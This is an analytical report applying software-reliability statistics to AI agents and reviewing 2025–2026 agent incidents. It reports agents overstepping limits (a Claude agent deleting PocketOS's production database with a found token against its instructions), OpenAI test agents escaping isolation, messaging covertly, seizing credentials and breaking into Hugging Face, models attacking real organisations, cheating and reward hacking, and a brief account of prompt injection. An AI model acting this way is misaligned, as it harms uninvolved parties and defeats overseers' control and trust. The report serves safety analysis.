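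To get exactly k/t, suppose the faults' rates range evenly over many orders of magnitude. For example, there are as many faults with rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The number of faults with rates between ε and ε + dε is then (k/ε) dε, and the total failure rate is

E(t) = ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t

Each tenfold range of failure rates contains about 2.3 times k faults, so k measures how faulty the program was to begin with. After t hours of testing and repair, the mean time to failure is t/k. If k is 100, a program tested and repaired for a million hours will fail about once every 10,000 hours.

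Brady and colleagues use a different argument, borrowed from thermodynamics. If people remove faults as fast as they discover them, the number of faults N falls at the rate E:

dN = −E dt

Brady and colleagues define S = N + Et, which changes by t dE. The failure rate E never rises, so S never exceeds the initial number of faults. Et can't exceed that number either, so E is at most a constant divided by t. They then argue that in a large system Et should stay close to a constant k once tests far outnumber the initial faults but are still far fewer than the possible inputs.

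The limit on E is solid, but whether E stays close to k/t depends on how failure rates are distributed among the faults. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if faults that very rarely cause failures are scarce enough, the overall failure rate eventually falls as 1/t², much faster than k/t. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they also derive a less pessimistic limit by assuming a log-normal distribution, which is also plausible. The best evidence for k/t is Adams's data, in which many commercial products had a similar spread of failure rates, covering several orders of magnitude.

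The theory makes several assumptions:

- The program has many faults, and they are independent of one another.
- Tests are random and resemble real use, which doesn't change.
- Someone notices every failure, traces it to its cause and repairs it at once.
- Repairs don't introduce new faults.

Vendors often violate these assumptions. For example, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them, according to Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if a fault has to cause eight failures before anyone repairs it, the limit on the failure rate is eight times higher but still falls as 1/t. Faulty repairs do less lasting damage, because further use eventually exposes the new faults too.

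Discovery can also slow less than the theory predicts. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 programmes that pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. After an initial rush, the weekly number of discoveries fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, so it dropped by only about a quarter each time a programme's age doubled. But they measured time in calendar weeks rather than hours spent searching, and they think the difference from the theory may come from how people schedule their work.

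### A part-time attacker against a large defender

These statistics can explain why attackers have such an advantage. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines a terrorist trying to break into the British Army's computer to steal a list of informers. The terrorist has a day job, so he can spend only 1,000 hours a year searching for bugs. The army's defender has the source code, dozens of experts and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours a year. The software has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of searching to find.

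Together the bugs appear at a rate of one per 1,000 hours (1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000), which gives these results for the first year:

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of searching | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Bugs found | 1 | about 10,000 |
| Chance of finding any particular bug | 0.0001% | 1% |

The defender has found 10,000 times as many bugs as the attacker, but there is only a 1% chance that they include the attacker's bug. Anderson's paper says that the defender finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of finding the attacker's, but those figures would require 100 million hours of testing. The correction strengthens his argument. After ten years, the attacker will have found about ten bugs, and the defender will probably have found only one of them. The defender would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding any particular bug.

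Anderson considers some things that could help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs the effort of 100 people, still far less than the defender's. A single change might remove a whole class of bugs, as memory-safe languages later did for much of Android's new code. Or the vendor could make the part of the system that enforces security small enough to check completely, although Anderson thought this would make work too difficult for the programmers whom vendors want to attract.

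More search time for both sides could also help the defender. If AI gave each side 1,000 times as many hours, the attacker would find about 1,000 bugs in a year, but the defender would search for 10 billion hours, ten times the average time it takes to find a given bug. The defender would miss only about 45 of the original million bugs, and the attacker would probably have found none of those. This calculation assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. If some are much harder to find, the attacker could still find one that the defender has missed.

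### The same flaws without an attacker

If nobody is attacking Anderson's imaginary program, a customer who uses it for 1,000 hours a year will still encounter about one bug a year, just as the attacker did. But she encounters it by chance, and it may not affect her again for a very long time. The attacker can save his bug for the worst moment and use it against every customer until someone fixes it. So the objection is right that the same flaw usually does more harm when there is an attacker.

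Ordinary use also helps vendors repair the right faults, because customers first report the faults they encounter most often, and those do most of the everyday damage. The vulnerability most useful to an attacker may never appear in ordinary use. *Software Security Growth Modeling* (Ozment, 2005) notes that many vulnerabilities require someone to enter abnormal data on purpose, so people may find them more slowly than other faults.

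Under the k/t rule, each doubling of total use halves the failure rate. This favours self-correction, provided vendors hear about the failures and fix them. But a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures, because more use creates more opportunities to fail. The number of new failures as total use grows from t to 2t is

∫ (k/t) dt = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

This number doesn't depend on t, so the next doubling reveals just as many new failures as the last one.

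The table applies the k/t rule to an agent with k = 100 and a million hours of past use, assuming total use doubles every six months. The figures are this reference's own calculations, not measurements of a real agent.

| Half-year | Hours of use added | New failures | Failure rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 million | 69 | 1 in 20,000 hours |
| Second | 2 million | 69 | 1 in 40,000 hours |
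| Third | 4 million | 69 | 1 in 80,000 hours |
| Fourth | 8 million | 69 | 1 in 160,000 hours |

An individual customer would rightly say that the agent had become much more reliable, but someone counting accidents in the news would see no improvement. If customers instead added a million hours of use every half-year, the number of new failures per half-year would fall from 69 to 41, then 29, then 22. If total use quadrupled every half-year, there would be about 139 new failures in each one.

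Whether a steady number of failures is tolerable depends on how much damage each one does. The formula also works for serious failures alone, if there are enough of them for the statistics to apply. Suppose one in a thousand new failures is catastrophic, however common or rare the fault behind it. The expected number of catastrophes is then about 0.07 per half-year, which implies a 43% chance of at least one within four years. That chance would be much smaller if vendors repaired the most dangerous faults before anyone encountered them, and larger if customers gave the agent more powerful access as its everyday reliability improved.

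### Failure rates too low to test

Someone deciding whether to connect an agent to a payment system would want to know the agent's failure rate in advance. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to measure very low failure rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a stricter standard than the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures. The system's mean time to failure would be 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

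Extrapolating the improvement from a shorter test still leads to impractical testing times, as Butler and Finelli found with data from six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the last few bugs appear so rarely. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

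AI agent vendors have some advantages here, because they can run many copies at once and may not need such a low failure rate. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one in n tasks, a tester needs about 3n tasks in a row without a failure. At ten cents a task, testing for a failure rate of one in a million would cost about $300,000, which a large vendor can easily afford. Testing for one in a billion would cost about $300 million.

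Butler and Finelli also acknowledge that testers can measure very low failure rates in a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same standard in about 16 months. An agent that deletes files once a day might be such a system. But the tests would have to resemble real requests, and someone would have to check whether each deletion was right.

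Once customers are using an agent, evidence accumulates much faster. A million copies working around the clock would complete a billion hours in six weeks. The vendor would learn a lot about rare failures, but only after customers had taken the risk.

### New uses and new models

Experience with an agent is most informative when customers keep using it in the same way. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a hypothetical program with a common section followed by two branches, all of equal length. During testing, 99% of runs take the first branch. Customers then use both branches equally, so the second branch runs 50 times as often as before, and the upper bound on the program's failure rate rises about 17-fold. If the testers had used both branches equally, a change in how customers used them would not have raised the bound.

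The Ariane 5 rocket failed after a change of this kind. On its first flight, in June 1996, it veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Its navigation software came from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One part of the software, useful only before lift-off, kept running during the flight. Ariane 5's path produced a larger value for horizontal movement than that part could handle, and the navigation computer shut itself down.

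Engineers had identified seven numbers in the program that might cause this kind of error and had protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin. Nobody had tested the navigation unit with Ariane 5's flight path, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The board criticised the assumption that software is correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended the opposite.

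Customers change how they use an agent whenever they connect a new tool. If an agent has worked for 10 million hours but spent only 10,000 of them making payments, the relevant t for mistakes that occur only in payments is 10,000 hours. A new group of customers can also affect reliability. Bishop and Bloomfield found that the reliability of a telephone switch fell after long use, apparently because the manufacturer was installing it at new sites with different settings.

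A new model is a bigger change, because it may have faults that no earlier model had. Compare two agents with k = 100. The vendor has already tested and repaired the older one over a million hours of use, and another million hours would reveal 69 new failures. The newer one has had 100,000 hours of realistic testing before release. Its first million hours of use would reveal

100 × ln(1,100,000 / 100,000) ≈ 240 failures

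The newer agent would need a k of about 29 to do as well as the older one over that period. It might achieve this, since vendors can test a new model on every task its predecessors got wrong, and a more capable model may make fewer mistakes from the start. Restarting the count from zero is therefore too pessimistic, but a predecessor's good record is weak evidence about rare faults in the new model.

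Ordinary software has a milder version of the same problem. Anderson suggests that vendors may add new code just fast enough to cancel the benefit of their repairs, so a product's reliability never improves much. An AI company that replaces its model every few months could likewise see little improvement in reliability.

### Many copies of one model

The k/t rule also assumes that someone fixes a fault after its first failure. This is unrealistic when thousands of copies of an agent encounter the same fault at once. Suppose a bank changes the layout of its statements overnight, and 20,000 copies of an accounting agent misread the new layout the next morning. This would count as one fault in the statistics, but 20,000 customers would have wrong accounts before the vendor could respond. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, which was too late to prevent a widespread outage.

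A customer can't protect against software faults by running a second copy of the same program as a backup. Ariane 5 had two navigation units with identical software, and they failed almost simultaneously. Different versions of a program can also fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that compared 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

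Testing may not reveal faults that two programs share. If the programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably miss the problem. Two agents from different vendors may be a better safeguard than two copies of one agent, but because they could still share undetected faults, multiplying their failure rates would not give a reliable estimate of how often both fail.

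Having many copies of one model is also a great advantage because a single repair can reach all of them. One training change might even remove thousands of faults, as Anderson hoped a new compiler would. For example, a vendor could train its agent to check for a backup before deleting anything, whatever the customer asked for. If this reduced k from 100 to 20, the next doubling of use would reveal about 14 new failures instead of 69. This is the best statistical reason to expect agents to improve faster than ordinary software.

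Training can change many behaviours at once, so fixing one fault may introduce others. An agent that learns to check for backups might become less careful about whose files it is deleting. The vendor can test for common side effects before releasing the change, but rare ones could go unnoticed until customers encounter them.

### Prompt injection brings back the attacker

Attackers cause some agent failures, for example through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in the material a language model is working on. This works because the model receives that material and its user's instructions as one stream of text. It has to use the content to determine which parts to follow, and can treat the attacker's instructions as the user's.

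Prompt injection removes most of the protection that comes from a fault being rarely triggered. For example, an unusual phrase might make an agent forward its user's files to a stranger, but appear in ordinary emails only once in a billion hours of use. This fault would hardly matter without an attacker, but an attacker who discovered the phrase could send it to every user the same day.

The attacker can also keep trying. If an agent ignores 99.9% of injected instructions, an attacker who makes 5,000 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. He can then try the successful wording against other customers who use the same agent. A vendor can reduce the damage by limiting what the agent may do after it reads something from a stranger.

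Accidents that result from recklessness can share a cause with attacks. An agent might read an old maintenance manual that says "delete all records before restarting" and obey it, although the manual's writer never meant to instruct an agent. If vendors teach agents to ignore attackers' instructions, they may prevent this kind of accident too. Attackers could lead vendors to fix some faults that ordinary use would take years to reveal.

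### When the agent does the searching

An agent can also come across rare faults because it is looking for a way to finish its task. The k/t rule doesn't account for this search because it assumes that use triggers faults at random.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a full server, and one in every 10,000 possible methods deletes something irreplaceable that nobody has protected. An agent that chose a method at random would do this once in 10,000 attempts. But if every safe method fails, a persistent agent might try 5,000 different ones, giving it about a 39% chance of reaching a dangerous one. The agent would be searching for gaps in its restrictions almost as an attacker would, though without wanting to cause harm.

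People who study AI risk disagree about how far this comparison goes. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that building safe AI requires a "security mindset", the habit of assuming that something intelligent will look for any weakness. Quintin Pope disagrees in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, arguing that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security; parents, for example, don't treat their children as attackers. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* agrees with Yudkowsky, at least about AI systems smarter than people. It argues that such a system may find unforeseen ways to reach its goal, which would challenge its designers much as an intelligent opponent would.

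Pope's point seems right for most everyday tasks, because an agent that can easily book a hotel has no reason to look for a loophole. Arbital's argument better fits difficult tasks, where the obvious methods fail and the agent keeps trying. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test may be an example. More capable agents could be more dangerous on such tasks because they can try more methods, but they may also be better at recognising which ones their users would forbid. Newer models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, though those tests were not designed to make every permitted method fail.

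Vendors can test whether agents will break rules to finish a task by giving them tasks they can't complete any other way and counting how often they stop and ask. A few hundred runs could reveal a tendency that ordinary use might not expose for years.

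## The record of AI agents in 2025 and 2026

AI agents have now caused enough accidents to show how vendors respond. Two of the best-documented cases happened in 2026. A programming agent deleted a small company's database in April, and agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers in July. In both cases, the agents were trying to get around an obstacle.

### The database that PocketOS lost

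PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool, was working on a test copy of this software when a login failed. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and sent the command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

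Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Nine seconds later the real database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS's most recent remaining backup was three months old.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. That may be true, but language models can invent reasons for their actions, so the record of the agent's commands is better evidence than its explanation.

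The loss mostly hurt people who had no say in choosing the agent. When drivers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that his post about the accident drew 4.5 million views, and that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of joining the discussion. A customer with less publicity might have waited longer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* also reports that PocketOS got its data back, after more than 30 hours of disruption.

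At least four companies could have prevented the accident. Railway could have asked for confirmation before deleting data, stored backups separately or limited what each token could do. Crane says Railway's customers had been asking for limited tokens for years. He had created the token involved to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, and Anthropic had trained the model. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* also blames PocketOS for using the agent on live systems, though Crane says he didn't knowingly give it that access.

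Restoring the data did not remove the cause of the damage. Crane's account lists the changes he wanted, such as a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. He wrote it before the recovery, so it can't show whether the vendors made those changes.

The software company Replit had already made one such change after a similar accident. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised and within days announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. This was the kind of self-correction the optimists expect, but it protected only Replit's customers, and another vendor's agent made much the same mistake nine months later. Crane also describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after its user had told it to run nothing.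 A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the fullest first-hand account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had left off some of its usual safeguards for the test and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

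The test in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck bypassed their isolation, left messages for one another and looked for the answers elsewhere. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and reached some of Hugging Face's private data and login details. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones, which supports the idea that agents look for loopholes mainly when the permitted methods fail. Most of the agents already had the answers by the time of the break-in, so it did not improve their scores, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI would check how they got them.

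The case is only partly an example of recklessness. No person directed the attack, and the agents were mostly fixated on the test. But some of them stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. That behavior is closer to power-seeking than to the accidents at issue here.

Hugging Face had to contain and investigate an intrusion by OpenAI's agents, although it wasn't working for OpenAI. It saw no tampering with its public content, according to Agentpedia's summary of its disclosure. The agents also used publicly exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July. OpenAI's customers lost no data or service, so they had no direct reason to leave.

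OpenAI was best placed to prevent the break-in, and it had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. Security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the response didn't realise what the messages had been for. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. The staff had closed the routes they knew about but hadn't addressed why the agents were looking for them.

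OpenAI also had software that read its models' reasoning and raised an alarm when they planned something dangerous, but used it only on other projects. It later calculated that the latest version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a separate test, adding the instructions and controls that surround the public version of ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

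OpenAI did much more than close the latest route. It withdrew the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of models it planned to release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests like this one, and it expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can rule out danger within 30 minutes. It is also rewarding models in training for stopping safely when a task is impossible, which addresses the cause more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published eight days after the incident report, includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and declines to exploit a planted weakness during difficult tasks.

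These are serious corrections, and OpenAI says they came at significant cost. But OpenAI made them after the break-in, and it had changed much less after the smaller failures in May and early July.

### The same failure at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, they did. The six runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

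Anthropic found the first three incidents within two days of starting to look and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. A wider search then found a fourth incident, from January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic had therefore held evidence of the problem for about six months before looking for it. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites similar incidents at Meta and at AISI itself.

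Several companies made a similar mistake without telling one another, perhaps because most of them didn't know they had made it. Anthropic's incidents happened before OpenAI's disclosure, so they don't show a company ignoring a known lesson.

One hopeful sign is that the newest of the three Anthropic models involved in the incidents stopped once it recognised that its target was real. The oldest also recognised that its target was real but kept attacking, and the middle one convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases that were not designed as a comparison.

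AISI did make a comparison, and its results went the other way. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. It counted how often the model attacked outside software projects that weren't part of the task. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives the rates:

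| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% (smaller set of tests) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra often asked for permission first. It always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as permission. On the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, stating more plainly what was off limits cut full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear instructions therefore help a great deal, but an attack rate of 8% is still far too high for irreversible actions.

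AISI acknowledges that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation, which could explain some of its behaviour. OpenAI had described its new training only a month earlier, so Astra may also have received little of it. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a dangerous tendency grew as models became more capable.

### Destructive actions in successive models

Developers release each major model with a system card that describes its safety tests. These cards would be the best evidence of self-correction if they reported the same test for every model, but developers often change their tests. OpenAI did give three successive programming models the same tests for destructive actions.

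OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why it built the first test. Its agents had been more likely to attempt something destructive when a user changed files while they were working. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting changes, and rewarded it for leaving those changes alone. The second test measures whether an agent can clean up after a long, difficult task without touching the user's work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking gives these scores, shown here as percentages:

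| Measure (higher is better) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 76% | 88% | 86% |
| Preserved the user's work during clean-up | 18% | 8% | 53% |
| Reversed its own changes perfectly | 9% | 1% | 18% |

On the first test, the failure rate fell from 24% to 12% and then rose to 14%. No law required OpenAI to measure this or train against it, so the improvement is good evidence for self-correction. The fault was common and annoyed paying customers.

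The second test suggests that such corrections may not spread to similar situations. GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the first test but worse on the second, although both measure whether an agent leaves other people's work alone. The score on the second test rose to 53% only after OpenAI trained for that situation too. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these figures don't measure how often an agent will destroy a customer's files in ordinary use.

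### Gray Swan's comparison of vendors

Independent tests can show how much vendors differ. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, meets a goal in a way that defeats the purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In a small-scale example of almost exactly the kind of accident that matters here, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

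| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in its ranking. Five months earlier, AISI had caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The tests differ too much to show a trend, but OpenAI and Anthropic may well have improved after their embarrassments that summer. Low rates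 are evidently achievable, so vendors with high rates can't easily blame the technology.

The ranking warrants caution. Gray Swan sells security services to the companies it ranks, and its news page lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its users. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for vendors to train on them, but a model that recognises a test may still behave better than usual. A test of this size would probably also miss failures as rare as those Anthropic found.

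A low cheating rate for one agent may not hold for a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. That is discouraging for companies that use agents in groups, because a vendor or customer would normally correct an agent by rejecting a bad shortcut.

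### Whether safer models win customers

Nobody appears to have shown that customers prefer AI models that cheat less. Gray Swan's ranking is too new to have affected sales, and it doesn't track them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are popular and have low cheating rates, but they are also some of the most capable, so we can't infer from their popularity what customers think of cheating. A better test would compare two models with similar prices and abilities but very different cheating rates, and follow their sales after the rates were published.

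Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan have predicted that benchmarks will drive improvement. This is plausible, because published scores let customers compare qualities they can't see for themselves. According to InternetUA, most public data on the safety of AI models has come from the developers' own tests, and independent scores could help businesses choose. OpenAI's test for destructive actions also shows that a company can improve quickly once it measures a fault. But customers may assume that one good score covers everything.

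### What incident databases leave out

Collections of reported incidents describe real use, but they aren't necessarily a better guide than tests. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has published 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving. Its *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* classes 622 of them as destructive and 121 as severe, and about 79% as involving little or no lasting harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model classified them. They come from sites used by programmers, such as GitHub and Hacker News, so they probably miss failures in other kinds of work, such as an accountant's agent misfiling an invoice.

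Other collections have different gaps. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the research organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The catalogue excludes honest mistakes, which can do just as much damage. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes entries with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss, although PocketOS later recovered its data.

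OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 cases of AI misbehaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The rate rose fivefold in six months, faster than general discussion of the subject, so growing public interest doesn't fully explain the rise. But people were also giving agents more and harder work. Without knowing how many tasks agents completed, we can't tell whether each task became more dangerous.

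These collections overrepresent failures, because users post about a deleted database but not about the thousand tasks that went well. They also miss failures that go unnoticed, and the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins. Vendors could provide much better figures, since they know how many tasks their agents attempt, but they have little reason to publish them.

### Market pressure and legal pressure

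Whether these repairs count as self-correction depends on why vendors made them. Replit's change in 2025 and OpenAI's training against destructive actions are the clearest cases of market pressure, because the failures were obvious and upset paying customers, and no regulator is known to have demanded a repair.

The response to the Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Fortune (2026) describes significant pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to share what it had learned. OpenAI also had its own reasons to act, since its agents had crashed one of its servers and taken control of a research cluster. But legal pressure began almost at once. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role. The bill would require large developers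 to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders and to report some serious events. The reporting rule covers only events outside structured testing, so it apparently would not have required OpenAI to report this one.

In October, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began during the summer. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts the companies' tests outside EU law. Neither regulator had imposed a penalty by 4 December. OpenAI announced its main changes in August, before the subpoenas became public, but it could have expected an investigation.

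Anthropic's delay of its next model is the most striking evidence of voluntary restraint. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the start of training by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Giving up six weeks in a fierce race is a real sacrifice for safety, but Anthropic was already under investigation, so the decision doesn't show what it would have done without legal pressure. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

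Customers seem to have had little influence on either decision. Their complaints have led vendors to fix faults that disrupt their everyday work, but customers lose nothing when a test harms a stranger's computers.

### The record against the four conditions

| Condition for self-correction | Evidence that agents meet it | Evidence that they don't | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses fall on whoever can fix the fault | OpenAI accepted delays to its research | Rental firms and Hugging Face suffered from agents they had not chosen | Whether the vendors compensated them |
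| Someone notices the failure and traces its cause | PocketOS traced the deletion the same day | OpenAI misread early warnings, and Anthropic missed an incident for about six months | How many failures nobody has noticed |
| A fix is affordable | Separate backups are cheap, and OpenAI already had the monitoring it needed | Changing how a model behaves has required long pauses in training | What the repairs cost |
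| Small failures share causes with large ones | The break-in grew out of ordinary cheating on a test | Progress on one test of destructive actions did not carry over to another | Whether fewer small failures mean fewer disasters |

Agents do worst on the first condition. Vendors' contracts usually limit their liability even to their own customers, and neither the rental firms' customers nor Hugging Face had a contract with the vendor whose agent harmed them. Whether agents meet the second condition depends on the type of failure, as the experiments on credence goods would suggest. A missing database is easy to notice, but Anthropic found its incidents only by searching more than a hundred thousand records.

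Precautions for AI agents are more affordable than securing millions of lines of old code was for software vendors. In both of the main cases, the cheapest precautions would have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. The companies didn't use them, which suggests that they underestimated the danger or had too little reason to care.

The fourth condition has the most encouraging evidence. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research published in August found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its title from the same idea. If the idea is right, a vendor that trains its agents not to cheat on small tasks also makes a large accident less likely, provided the training changes their general habits.
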